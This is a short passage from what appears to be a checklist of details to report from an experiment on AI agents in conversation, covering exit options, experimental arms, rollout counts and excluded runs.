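- whether an agent could skip a turn or end the conversation, and how many messages followed its first attempt to leave;
- separate results for the arms with no message, filler and a real message, if the researchers ran them;
- the number of rollouts per condition, the variation between identical runs, and any runs left out because of errors or unusable text.
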